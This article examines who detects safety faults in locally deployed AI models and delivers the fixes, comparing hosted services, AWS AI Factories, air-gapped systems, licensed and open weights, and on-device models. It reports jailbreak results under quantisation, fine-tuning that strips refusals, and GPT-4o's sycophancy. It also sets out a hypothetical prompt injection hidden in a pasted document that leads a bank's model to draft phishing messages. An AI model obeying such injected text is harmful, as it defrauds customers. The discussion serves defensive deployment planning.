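# Who keeps a locally deployed AI model safe and up to date when the customer controls the hardware

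## What is separated when a model runs on the customer's hardware?

Local deployment means running an AI model on machines the user controls, such as a hospital's servers, a bank's data centre or an employee's laptop. In the more familiar arrangement, a hosted service like ChatGPT, the user sends text over the internet, and the company that trained the model runs it on servers it chooses and sends back an answer. The provider is the organisation that trains and maintains the model. The customer is the organisation that uses it on its own premises or devices. The operator is whoever runs the machines day to day, which may be the provider, the customer or a cloud company.

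A provider that hosts its model can correct it at any time, because the provider trains the model, stores it and controls where it runs. In a local deployment, the customer runs the model but the provider keeps the knowledge and equipment needed to correct it, so a correction takes effect only after the provider produces it and the customer installs it.

*Hardware for Machine Learning* (2016) already described this division, with a model trained in the cloud and then downloaded to a device near the sensor, for applications where network traffic, delay or privacy made it undesirable to send the data away. Privacy is still a motive, and PYMNTS's *Small AI Models Give Banks a Way to Keep Sensitive Data In-House* (2026) covers new models that run on a laptop or a single chip. Saving money is another motive. Hale (2026), in *'We were highly skeptical about the cost of AI'*, reported that the financial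 technology company Revolut had cut its AI coding costs by replacing Anthropic's Claude with self-hosted models.

### Weights, checkpoints and inference

A language model is a network of simple computing units, and its weights (also called parameters) are the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. An algorithm finds these numbers during training by adjusting them when the model makes mistakes. The first and largest stage, pre-training, uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, narrower set of examples, such as radiology images or legal documents. It costs far less, so a customer who has the weights can do it too.

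A checkpoint is one complete, saved version of a model's weights. Anyone who can read it can copy it. A checkpoint with 70 billion weights at 16 bits (two bytes) each takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

Inference is running the trained model to produce outputs. For each token, which is a word or part of one, the machine reads through the weights and calculates what should come next. Ordinary inference doesn't change the weights, so a model that has answered a million questions on a customer's hardware still has the faults it had when the provider delivered it, even if users have complained about them.

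Reading all those weights takes time, so people who run models locally often quantise them, which means storing each weight at lower precision. At 4 bits, a weight can take only sixteen values. Seventy billion such weights would fill 35 gigabytes, and Vinjam and Narukulla (2025), in *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, put the total at 38 with scaling factors included. They calculate that a high-end laptop that reads 400 gigabytes a second from memory can generate ten or eleven tokens a second, since it reads all 38 gigabytes for each token, and that a data-centre chip with about eight times the bandwidth can generate around ninety. Providers sometimes quantise models before release. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the larger of two downloadable models as having 116.8 billion parameters in a 60.8-gibibyte checkpoint, which fits on one 80-gigabyte chip.

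Rounding a model's weights to fewer bits can change its safety behaviour. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with their 4-bit copies. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts (requests written to get round a model's refusals) at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits, though the 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. In a different test, Kaya forced the first eight tokens of a compliant reply. An AI judge labelled 18.0% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies harmful at 16 bits and 24.2% at 4 bits, and human labelling gave a larger rise. The third model showed no significant change in either test. The number of bits did not predict the outcome, since 4-bit builds from another common tool, llama.cpp, shifted neither Llama nor Qwen2.5.

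These models have three or four billion weights, and the shifts may well differ in size at 70 billion. Still, a provider's safety tests cover the checkpoint it tested. A customer who shrinks that checkpoint runs a slightly different model, and has to compare the two to find out whether the difference matters.

### Where a model's safety is kept

Part of what makes a model safe is in the weights. Alignment training, which teaches a model to follow its intended rules and refuse harmful requests, changes the same numbers that hold the model's knowledge of French or tax law. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models this way to refuse requests for illicit advice and to resist jailbreaks. Anyone who downloads the checkpoint also gets the results of that training.

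Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines one or more models with an interface and other software. External safeguards, such as input and output filters, monitoring for signs of misuse, and suspension of abusive users' accounts, belong to the system and are not in the checkpoint. OpenAI therefore warned that some businesses running gpt-oss would have to add their own safeguards to replicate the protections in its hosted products.

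A provider can send a filter along with the weights. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) think this is worth doing, but point out that whoever has the model can trivially switch the filter off. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) sorts safeguards by how much control the provider needs over the place where the model runs. Shutting out a malicious user requires control over access, which the provider gives up by offering the model for public download. Refusals learned in training work on the day of delivery without any such control, but fine-tuning can remove them. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

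A provider can also change a filter faster than it can change a model's weights. If a hosted model's weights have a fault, the provider can put a filter in front of the model while working on better weights. For a local model, that stopgap exists only if the customer runs a filter and is willing to update it.

### Six powers over a model

"Control" of a model covers at least six powers that different parties can hold. The table shows who holds each power in the two extreme cases, a hosted service and an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download and run.

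| Power | Hosted service | Downloaded open model |
|---|---|---|
| Start and stop the model | Provider | Customer |
| Read and copy the weights | Provider | Customer, and anyone else who downloads them |
| Alter the weights | Provider | Customer |
| Choose the version | Provider | Customer |
| See inputs and outputs | Provider and customer | Customer |
| Revoke use | Provider | Nobody, for copies already downloaded |

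The table slightly simplifies the hosted service. A customer can always stop sending requests, and some providers let customers fine-tune a model through an interface without showing them the weights. Commercial offers for local deployment fall between the two columns and divide the powers between provider and customer in various ways.

The power to read and copy the weights determines who holds most of the other powers. Someone with a usable copy can move it to another machine, run it there, fine-tune it, or keep it after the provider has published something better. This is why the last row has no holder for an open model. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do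 the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI can stop offering that model, but the copies people have already downloaded will keep working.

The provider also can no longer see the model's inputs and outputs. A bank keeps its prompts in the building so that no outsider, including the provider, can read them. That same privacy prevents the provider from noticing when the model starts giving dangerous answers.

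### The separation principle

Vinjam and Narukulla, two independent researchers, propose local deployment as a general rule for the industry, which they call the separation principle. They argue that training belongs in large central facilities and inference on hardware close to the data. The checkpoint passes from one to the other, and since it is only information, they say the provider should ship it as software.

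The paper's argument starts from the differences between training and inference. Training happens once per version and needs thousands of chips exchanging terabytes of data a second. Inference happens with every query and, for models up to about 70 billion weights at suitable precision, needs only one device. Providers run both on the same expensive chips, which the paper attributes to habit, billing by the token and immature software for running models locally. The paper puts the gap in computation at twelve to fourteen orders of magnitude, which looks too high for a whole query. A model with 70 billion weights performs roughly two operations per weight for each token, or about 10¹¹. That is already the top of the paper's range for an entire query, and a 500-token answer takes several hundred times as much computation. The energy table also has a unit error, since 5,600 watts for 2.2 seconds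 is 3.4 watt-hours and the table gives milliwatt-hours. The first author also has patents pending on several parts of the design. None of this weakens the basic point much, because a gap of ten orders of magnitude would support it just as well.

Vinjam and Narukulla list in a table what changes when inference moves to the customer. Most rows look like gains for the customer: queries stay in the building, answers arrive sooner, and an outage at the provider has no effect. Another row describes updates as "implicit, vendor-controlled, immediate" under central hosting and "explicit, customer-controlled, scheduled" under local inference.

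For new features, the customer's control over when to update is an improvement, or at worst an inconvenience. The customer gets no surprises and can test a new version before relying on it. But the customer also decides when to install a safety fix, and is likely to know least about the fault. The neighbouring rows make this problem harder to correct. If queries stay in the building, the provider cannot see the fault doing damage there. If the customer's model keeps running through an outage at the provider, it also keeps running after the provider decides to withdraw it. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about open-weight models, whose developers cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt a fix, whereas a host can roll one out to everybody.

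One would expect a paper that proposes this arrangement for a billion users to ask who answers for the model's alignment after delivery. It does not. Vinjam and Narukulla end with six open research problems:

- how to estimate a local model's quality without running the query in the cloud;
- how to go on training models on private data inside an organisation;
- how to account for energy;
- how to switch between model families without replacing everything;
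- how far quantisation can go;
- what chips designed purely for inference would look like.

The problem about private data comes closest to this issue. The paper concedes that its principle "freezes models after training", but its concern is that customers will want to adapt the model to their own documents. Safety patches, which change the weights to correct unsafe behaviour without retraining the whole model, appear once, in brackets, as an example of an update small enough to send efficiently as a list of differences. The design also includes licences tied to particular hardware and a system for reporting usage to providers. This system deliberately omits the text of prompts and answers, so a provider would learn how busy the machines are and roughly which topics come up, but would never see an unsafe reply.

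### A bank with a faulty model

A hypothetical bank runs a 70-billion-parameter model in its own data centre, where staff use it to summarise customers' letters and draft replies. The prompts are full of names and account details, so the bank wants to keep them in-house. The bank's own engineers operate the machines. The provider delivered the checkpoint some months ago and has seen none of the model's inputs or outputs since.

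Then the provider's testers discover a safety fault. Certain wording, hidden in a document that a user pastes in, makes the model stop refusing harmful requests. It will then help write messages that impersonate the bank and ask customers for their passwords. The fault is in the weights, so every copy of that checkpoint has it.

The provider can start blocking the form of words that afternoon for people who use the same model as a hosted service, and replace the weights when a corrected version is ready. Neither step changes the bank's copy. The provider can warn the bank if it knows the bank has the model, but it may not know if the bank simply downloaded it. Once warned, the bank can switch the model off or set up its own filter. It probably cannot repair the weights as the provider would, because even providers that publish their weights usually don't release the training data and code.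 The bank also has to decide when to install the corrected checkpoint. If it changes models once a quarter and the correction comes the day after a change, the faulty version stays in service for another three months unless the bank makes an exception.

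## Which arrangements exist, and who updates the model in each?

The hypothetical bank holds its own copy of the weights, so nobody outside the building can change them. Some other ways of bringing a model in-house would have left the updates to somebody else. At one extreme, a cloud company installs its own machines in the customer's data centre and runs a proprietary model on them. At the other, the customer downloads the model file and the provider never learns of the download.

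### A cloud company's machines in the customer's building

Until December 2026, a company that wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models had to send its prompts to somebody else's data centre. Early that month, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, announced that customers could run Claude in their own data centres. *Pour la première fois, Claude d'Anthropic peut tourner dans le data center* (Boero, 2026) reported that the same offer covers OpenAI's models. OpenAI had by then been selling its models through AWS's public cloud for just under six months (OpenAI, 2026).

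The offer is built on AI Factories, which AWS (2025) had launched a year earlier as a quick way to get its chips, storage and AI services into a customer's data centre. According to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026), the customer provides floor space and electricity, and AWS brings and runs all the equipment, which includes Nvidia's chips or Amazon's own Trainium chips. Only AWS personnel may operate the infrastructure and services, according to AWS's FAQ, so the customer's engineers can't take over.

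Suppose the bank replaced its own installation with an AI Factory. An employee's program would send a prompt to Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from many companies, and chips in the bank's building would process it and return the answer. AWS calls this part of the system the data plane, and promises that it stays inside the factory unless the customer connects it to services elsewhere. But the bank's administrators would manage the factory by logging in through a "parent Region", one of the clusters of data centres from which AWS runs its public cloud. The factory would appear on their screens beside that Region's other sites.

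Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) cautions that, because of that outside link, local inference doesn't make the service independent of the public cloud. It is unclear how well an AI Factory would work without the link. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude on-premises*, found no description from either company of a factory running without a network. AWS does warn buyers of Outposts, another of its products for customers' own sites, that the racks rely on their parent Region and aren't designed for disconnected operation. An AI Factory may cope better with a lost connection, but a bank that has to keep working through one would want that ability guaranteed in its contract.

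Most of the six powers stay with AWS and Anthropic. The bank could decide which of its accounts may use the factory, and it could stop sending requests. But it would not be entitled to take the weights, even though they must be in the building in some form for the chips there to use them. Cornelißen found no statement from either company about who owns the weights, and none that a customer may keep them. AWS says a factory can be used for fine-tuning but does not specify which models a customer may fine-tune. AWS also says its hardware shuts out its own staff. In *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально*, Сизов (2026) reported Amazon's claim that the latest version of that hardware, Nitro v7, is one reason Anthropic agreed to the arrangement.

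Only the bank would see its prompts and answers. Amazon promises that model providers have no access to customers' content, and that neither they nor AWS will train on it. Anthropic gives up less than it might seem, because it had already left AWS to run the machines for some customers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, AWS operates the inference system in Bedrock, while Anthropic operates a separate service that AWS customers can also buy. The AI Factory puts Bedrock's machines in the customer's building, and AWS still runs them. But Anthropic has to find any fault outside the factory and then get the correction into it.

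Cornelißen, drawing on an article by Anthropic, reports that new models reach the factories when they appear in AWS's Regions. AWS also says it works with the makers of closed-weight models to validate each one before offering it. A corrected Claude would therefore go from Anthropic to AWS, then to the Regions and the factory. The bank's engineers wouldn't have to install anything, which would be a large improvement on the bank's present position.

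Programs that use Bedrock normally request a model by a name that includes its version, so the arrival of a new version doesn't usually switch them over to it. If the bank's letter-summarising program requests the old version, it will keep getting that version until somebody edits the program or AWS retires the old model. In its public cloud, AWS gives ageing models an end-of-life date, after which requests to them fail. KBY Technologies' *Claude On Premises*, an advice piece for IT teams, treats the matter as unsettled for AI Factories and suggests asking AWS how new Claude versions arrive and who decides when to retire an old one. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, credits AWS with "lifecycle management", but in a sentence about facilities and deployment, so the phrase may refer only to the machines.

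Anthropic's commitment, as Cornelißen relays it, concerns new models. A safety fix might instead be a small repair to an existing model, such as a changed filter or slightly different weights under the same name. The bank would want to know whether such a fix reaches its factory on the same day as the Region or some weeks later.

The customer's country and hardware can also limit capability updates. Wheatley lists Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku as the general offer, with the Fable models available only in a limited number of regions, and a customer elsewhere can't get them by buying more hardware. A factory has only the chips the customer ordered, rather than the large pool in a public Region, and adding a newer generation requires an addendum to a private pricing agreement. A customer who wants to test a new version beside the old one presumably needs enough chips to run both.

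Vendors can revoke use of their models. Cornelißen points out that the customer has no say if a vendor changes the terms, switches off a model or has to obey an export ban, even though the customer owns the data centre. In Cornelißen's view, anyone worried about that needs an open model.

AWS has not published a price or a list of countries for the Claude offer. It estimates that deployment takes roughly three to six months after the customer hands over a finished data centre. In early December, the offer was so new that there was little experience to judge it by. Wheatley says the Turkish bank Akbank already uses Claude on-premises for customer support and risk management, but Amazon lists Akbank among the organisations still "looking to" do this, along with the Brazilian companies Petrobras (energy) and Forlex (legal technology). Amazon's account fits the deployment times better.

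### Proprietary weights inside a closed network

Some customers can't accept a permanent link to a cloud company. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories use air-gapped systems, which have no outside network connection, for their most secret work. Providers have put proprietary models on these systems too.

Google Distributed Cloud is a package of Google's cloud software and hardware for customers' own sites. One version stays connected to Google. The air-gapped version needs no connection to Google or the internet, even for management, and the customer can have Google, a partner company or its own staff run it. In 2025 Google began offering Gemini, its main family of models, on both.

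With an air gap, the operator has to fetch every update. After Google publishes a release, somebody downloads it on a connected machine, checks that it really came from Google, carries it across the gap and loads it. The operator then schedules the upgrade. At a secret site, each of those steps may need a security officer's approval. Google can't check remotely that the upgrade took place, so it depends on somebody at the site to report it. If Google's own staff are the operators, the company at least has employees on site. If the customer runs the site, a safety fix for Gemini doesn't take effect until the customer installs it, as at the hypothetical bank. The customer still has no more right to alter or copy the model than an AI Factory's tenant does.

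The main omission from Google's announcements is how long new Gemini versions take to reach air-gapped systems, and Google has not publicly committed to a maximum delay. A version that Google has replaced in its public cloud could still be the newest one available on those systems.

In one case, OpenAI went further and put a model on a customer's own machine. In January 2025 it announced that, with Microsoft, it would deploy o1 or another o-series reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering) on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Scientists from Los Alamos and two other US nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, were to share it. Los Alamos planned to run Venado on a classified network.

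The laboratory controls that machine and the network around it. It received OpenAI's proprietary weights, which OpenAI did not then let any ordinary customer hold. OpenAI described a selective review of uses in nuclear security, with advice on AI safety from OpenAI researchers who hold security clearances. This is a sensible substitute for the monitoring OpenAI does on its own servers, but a few cleared researchers can review proposed projects much more easily than every answer the model gives.

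OpenAI allowed for a later model to replace the first by writing "o1 or another o-series model". It did not announce a replacement schedule or explain whether it could require a replacement if it found a fault. A corrected version would have to enter the classified network under the laboratory's security rules. This arrangement works for a government laboratory with its own supercomputer and a close relationship with the provider, but it would be hard to repeat for several thousand banks.

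Mistral, a French AI company, and Cohere, a Canadian one, sell private deployment as a standard commercial product. The customer gets the model, a licence and help with installation, then runs the model on its own servers or in its own cloud account. Cohere packages a model with the software that serves it and also supports air-gapped sites. The customer's engineers start and stop the package and decide when to install the next one.

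The weights in these deals are often public. In 2025 Cohere released Command A, a model for businesses, and let anyone download the weights for non-commercial use. A bank that pays for Command A is buying the right to use it commercially, along with Cohere's support. Cohere controls how the bank uses the model through the contract, rather than through sealed hardware as in an AI Factory. If Cohere refused to renew the licence, the files would still run, but the bank would stop using the model because its lawyers told it to.

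Of all the commercial offers, this one best fits the bank in the example. Unlike with a plain download, Mistral or Cohere knows who the bank is and how to reach it. If a tester finds that hidden wording in a document disables the model's refusals, the provider can warn the bank the same day and later send a new package, which the bank installs itself. Before signing, the bank should ask how long the provider will keep fixing the version it bought. If the provider fixes only its newest model, the bank will have to switch models and retest each time it needs a safety fix.

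### Models that come with a phone or browser

Many people have a language model on their device without having chosen one. Google's Gemini Nano, a small model, runs on some Android phones and in Chrome on desktop computers. Apple includes a model of about three billion weights in the operating systems of its newer phones and computers. In both cases the user owns the hardware, but Google or Apple decides which version of the model it runs.

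On Android, a part of the system called AICore keeps a copy of Gemini Nano that several apps can share. AICore downloads, updates and runs the model and applies safety checks, so developers who use it don't have to ship a model with their apps. Chrome similarly checks for a newer version of Gemini Nano when the browser starts, downloads it in the background while the old one stays in use, and then switches to the new one. Google sends the whole model each time rather than just the changes. It says the weights can change a lot between versions and patching such large files is slow.

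This is the only form of local deployment in which a provider can correct a model on millions of machines without asking anyone. The update takes no more effort from users than an ordinary browser update, though computers that are switched off, offline or short of disk space will miss it for a while. Users can turn the features off. A company's administrators can block Chrome from downloading the model, but the setting doesn't let them stay on a particular version. So even the hypothetical bank, which guards its large model carefully, may have a second language model, updated on Google's schedule, on its staff's laptops.

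Apple updates its model through operating system updates, so an owner who puts off a system update also puts off the new model. Developers can train adapters, small add-on modules that specialise the model for a task. Each adapter works with only one version of the model, so developers have to retrain their adapters whenever Apple releases a new version. This lets Apple change the model without first checking every developer's adapter.

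Google can replace the version of Gemini Nano that Chrome uses, but it can't keep the model's weights secret. Chrome stores them in a file on the user's disk, and a determined user can copy the file and experiment with it. Google can't replace a copy that somebody has moved to another folder. It apparently accepts this for a model this small. It would be surprising if any company distributed its strongest model this way.

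Prompts to these models normally stay on the device, so Google and Apple have to find faults through their own tests or user reports. This makes them slow to learn of a fault, though they can deliver a fix quickly.

### Open weights

An open-weight provider has no system for delivering updates, including safety fixes, so it depends on users to come back and download each new version. When DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, improved its R1 reasoning model in May 2025, it uploaded the new checkpoint to Hugging Face under a new name. Copies of the January version that people had already downloaded did not change, and that version stayed on Hugging Face, where people could still choose it by mistake or out of preference.

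Providers sometimes change a model's files without changing its name. Hugging Face keeps a history of each model's files, and the software commonly used to load them fetches the newest version unless the user specifies an earlier one. A developer whose machine is online may therefore get a changed model without noticing. A server that loads the model from its own disk is unaffected.

Converted copies add another delay. Many people who run models at home or on small servers download a 4-bit version that a volunteer or a software company made from the provider's files. When the provider releases a fix, whoever made that version has to convert the new checkpoint and upload it, and then users have to replace their copies. If the volunteer has lost interest, users of that version may never get the fix, even if they check for updates regularly. The problem is worse for modified models, because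 their makers also have to repeat the fine-tuning.

OpenAI released gpt-oss under a permissive licence, Apache 2.0, which doesn't require anyone to install a later version. Such a requirement would be odd, because providers that publish weights want people to build on them, and part of the attraction is that nobody can take the model away or change it in a finished product.

A company can also rent an open model from a hosting firm, which then does the updating. Cornelißen mentions that the German firm Hetzner had just begun to offer this. The hosting firm runs the machines, chooses which versions to offer, and can install a fix for all its customers at once, as a proprietary provider would. The customer can still leave and run the same weights elsewhere, which no AI Factory customer can do. This may be the better arrangement for an organisation that doesn't need to keep its text in its own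 building, but the bank does need to, and chose local deployment for that reason.

### A case where the provider insisted on the cloud

By contrast, in early 2026 OpenAI described its agreement with the US Department of War (the Trump administration's 2025 name for the Department of Defense) as covering only cloud deployment, with OpenAI keeping full discretion over its safety systems. If so, the department agreed to this despite having its own classified networks and strong reasons to want a model that no company can interrupt.

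OpenAI linked the design to three uses it wanted to prevent: mass surveillance inside the United States, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. It promised not to supply models without safety training. It also ruled out putting models on "edge devices" (hardware in the field, such as a drone or a vehicle), where someone might use them in an autonomous weapon. Security-cleared OpenAI staff would stay involved. OpenAI argued that running the model in the cloud would let it verify for itself that the department respected the limits, partly by running classifiers (programs that sort requests or answers into permitted and forbidden) and updating them as needed.

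The need for updates explains much of OpenAI's position. A classifier on a disconnected machine can block only the uses its makers had thought of when they delivered it, and OpenAI wanted to be able to change what it blocked later. A year before, the company had agreed to put a model on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, so it evidently didn't regard on-site deployment as unacceptable in every government setting. But the users there were scientists at three laboratories, and OpenAI could review the kinds of project they had in mind. A military department has far more users, and some of their possible uses were ones OpenAI meant to prevent.

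OpenAI published only parts of the contract, and how much the arrangement achieves depends on details it kept private. A classified cloud also limits who may look at the traffic. Outsiders can't tell how much of it OpenAI's cleared staff see, or what would happen if the department objected to a new filter that got in its way. The statement is good evidence of what OpenAI thinks it needs to keep a model safe after delivery, but weaker evidence that the safeguards work.

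The table compares the powers each party holds in each arrangement. "Provider" means the company that trained the model. For phones and browsers, that company also makes the platform.

| | AWS AI Factory | Closed network (Google air-gapped, Los Alamos) | Licensed weights (Mistral, Cohere) | Phone or browser | Open weights, run by the customer | OpenAI and the Department of War |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
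| Operates the machines | AWS | Google, a partner or the customer; at Los Alamos, the laboratory | Customer | User | Customer | Cloud operator |
| Start and stop the model | AWS; customer can stop using it | Operator | Customer | User and provider | Customer | OpenAI and cloud operator; customer can stop using it |
| Read and copy the weights | Provider; no stated right for the customer | Provider; customer's access not public | Customer | Provider; in Chrome, also the user | Anyone | Provider |
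| Alter the weights | Provider; customer's options not public | Provider | Provider; customer within the licence | Provider; Apple's developers can add adapters | Anyone | Provider |
| Choose the version | Customer, from what AWS and the provider offer | Operator, from the provider's releases | Customer | Provider | Customer | OpenAI; customer's say not public |
| See inputs and outputs | Customer | Customer | Customer | User and the app in use | Customer | Customer; OpenAI to an extent not public |
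| Revoke use | AWS and provider | Provider, through the contract | Provider, through the licence | Provider | Nobody | OpenAI, within the contract |
| How a new version arrives | Through AWS, when its Regions get it | Somebody brings it into the closed network | Customer installs a new package | Automatic download or system update | Customer downloads it, or doesn't | OpenAI updates the cloud deployment |

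## How does the provider find a fault and deliver the fix?

Fixing a faulty model takes eight steps. Somebody detects the fault. The provider corrects it, tests the correction, signs it and delivers it. The machine running the model verifies the files and activates the new version, and somebody confirms that the fault is gone. With a hosted model, one company carries out all eight steps on machines it controls. With the hypothetical bank's 70-billion-parameter model, the provider prepares the fix and the bank installs it, and each lacks information that the other has.

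### Detecting a fault without seeing the traffic

Providers keep records of hosted traffic partly to catch faults like this one. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic wants the records so it can catch new kinds of attack, new jailbreaks and abuse spread over many requests, and reduce false alarms from its safeguards. A provider with a month of records might notice the same odd wording in documents from unrelated accounts. It could then search the records to see who had used the wording and whether it had worked, and later replay those attempts against the corrected model. The provider can't do any of this with traffic that stays inside the bank.

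The simplest substitute is a report from the customer. But an employee has to notice that something is wrong, and the one who pasted in the document may see only a strange draft and delete it. The bank's lawyers may also object to sending out a prompt full of account details. If the bank does send a report, the provider can try to reproduce the failure on its own machines, because it has the same checkpoint. It needs the prompt (with the names removed, if the failure still occurs without them), the software settings, and the precision at which the bank runs the model, since a 4-bit copy can fail where the original doesn't.

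The provider can also red-team its own copy, which means having testers try to make the model misbehave. This works as well on the checkpoint of a local model as on that of a hosted one, and it revealed the bank's fault. If the provider also sells the model as a hosted service, attacks on the hosted copy give local customers early warning. Testers are more likely to miss faults that depend on a model's surroundings, such as the bank's letter-processing software, which the provider has no copy of to test. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, expected some risks to appear only after release, through interactions with other systems, unforeseen misuse, or new ways to get more out of an existing model.

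Vinjam and Narukulla would have local machines send the provider statistics with noise added, a technique called local differential privacy. Each machine distorts its own figures before sending them, so nobody outside receives the true ones. For topics, software on the machine sorts each query into one of K clusters. It reports the true cluster with probability

e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1)

and otherwise picks one of the other clusters at random. A small ε protects privacy better, and a large one gives more accurate statistics.

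With twenty clusters and ε = 1, for example, the software reports the true cluster 12.5% of the time and each of the other nineteen 4.6% of the time, so a single report reveals very little. The provider can estimate a topic's share by subtracting the expected noise from a large number of reports. With 1,000 reports, the smallest batch Vinjam and Narukulla would send, that estimate has a standard error of about eight percentage points. The provider would need roughly 28 million reports to pick out a topic that makes up one query in a thousand.

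Even exact counts would probably miss the bank's fault, because fraudulent and genuine messages to the bank's customers belong to the same topic. A count of alarms from a local safety filter would be more useful. Vinjam and Narukulla's examples, such as loading frequency, speed, query length and user feedback, don't include this count, but the same noisy channel could carry it.

### Monitoring rules for the strongest models

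Some providers require monitoring for customers who use their most capable models. Now that Claude is available in customers' own data centres, this raises the question of how the requirement applies there. Anthropic introduced its rule on 9 June 2026. The rule affects organisations that had arranged for nobody to keep their prompts, including those that use Claude through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft. The terms for Anthropic's other models are unchanged. When Claude Fable 5 came out that month, AWS required customers to turn on data sharing with the provider before they could send requests to the model.

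The rule became looser in September, with Fable 5.1. Anthropic and AWS introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the records used to detect misuse in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems still examine the records. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that any alert goes to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads it, so the customer has to employ people to review alerts. The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier. For Bedrock customers outside the scheme, Amazon may keep prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and its staff may review them for safety, according to IT Brief Australia.

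AWS (2026) calls Fable 5.1 a "Covered Model" and says that the extra rules on retention, safety review and access apply wherever anyone offers it. That presumably includes AI Factories in the countries where customers can get Fable on them. Amazon also promises "Zero Operator Access", meaning that its own operators can't get at customers' content, so it's hard to see how a review by Amazon's staff would work on site. However, Amazon makes that promise for Bedrock "during inference", which leaves room for a record that somebody reads afterwards. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would fit an AI Factory better, but a customer whose prompts must stay in the building would also need the storage and scanning software there. It is unclear whether AWS offers this.

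These rules don't cover the hypothetical bank, which runs a different model under its own control, but the bank could copy the design. The provider would supply a program that scans the bank's records for signs of misuse and alerts the bank's security staff, and the bank would decide what to pass on. The provider would learn less than it does from ordinary hosted traffic, though perhaps not much less than Anthropic now learns about hosted customers who have joined its scheme.

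### Limiting the damage before a fix exists

Correcting the weights takes time, and somebody has to contain the fault in the meantime. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien and colleagues, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, September 2023) was an early attempt to plan for this. It borrows the methods that computer security teams use for break-ins and divides the work into four stages: preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up. It also lists five kinds of response, and the table compares what each would mean for a hosted model and for the bank's copy.

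| Response | Hosted model | The bank's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Provider blocks accounts or groups | Bank removes employees' access |
| Limit frequency | Provider caps outputs per hour | Bank sets a cap in its own software |
| Restrict capabilities | Provider filters outputs or shortens the text the model can read | Bank does the same, if it has the software |
| Restrict uses | Provider forbids high-stakes uses and checks the traffic | Provider changes the licence or sends advice; bank enforces it |
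| Shut down | Provider withdraws the model from everybody | Provider stops supplying it; the copy runs until the bank stops it |

A provider could carry out these responses on the bank's copy only if it had a connection to the machine and the machine's software executed its commands. Otherwise, it could only ask the bank to make the changes. In an example from the report, a company finds that people are using its model to run a political destabilisation campaign, and cuts the number of prompts each customer may send per hour, except for safety-critical customers it had approved beforehand. A provider can't impose that limit on copies running on machines it doesn't control. O'Brien and colleagues said that their framework covered only models whose access the developer or another upstream party still controls. For open models such as Llama 2, they called the restrictions "largely unenforceable".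 They advised developers to keep control over access and to be careful when a partner holds the weights.

Much of the preparation still makes sense for the bank. O'Brien and colleagues wanted developers to decide in advance what would trigger a response, who could order it and what customers would use in the meantime, and to write the possible responses into contracts. The bank and its provider could agree, for instance, that the bank will switch off the letter-drafting tool within four hours of a serious warning, even on a Sunday, and that staff will go back to templates. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, a 2024 follow-up, added that such responses need continuous logging and thresholds set in advance.

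The bank can do the logging, since it sees all of its own prompts. This recovers much of what the provider lost. Once the provider's testers have found the dangerous wording, they can send it to the bank, which can search its records for it without showing them to anyone. If the wording turns up, the bank will know which employee pasted in the document, on what day, and what the model wrote.

### What to change

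The provider can correct the fault by sending a new checkpoint, an adapter, a delta update or a change to an external filter. A new checkpoint replaces all the weights. It is the largest option, at 140 gigabytes, but the simplest to reason about, because the bank then has exactly the file the provider tested. However, the bank also gets any other changes the provider made between the two versions.

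An adapter leaves the old weights in place and adds a small module whose output adjusts theirs. In the usual design, each large matrix of weights gets two thin matrices, and the software multiplies these together and adds the product to the original. A square matrix with 8,192 rows holds 67 million weights. A rank-16 adapter for that matrix consists of one matrix with 16 columns and another with 16 rows, which together hold about 262,000 weights, or 0.4% as many. At that ratio, an adapter for the whole model would take up roughly half a gigabyte. The bank could remove it if it caused trouble.

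An adapter can't always reproduce the change that full retraining would make. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. In the four models they measured, the changes had over 99% of the maximum rank. A rank-16 adapter can match such a change only approximately. A provider that has retrained the hosted model would therefore have to make and test a separate adapter for the bank.

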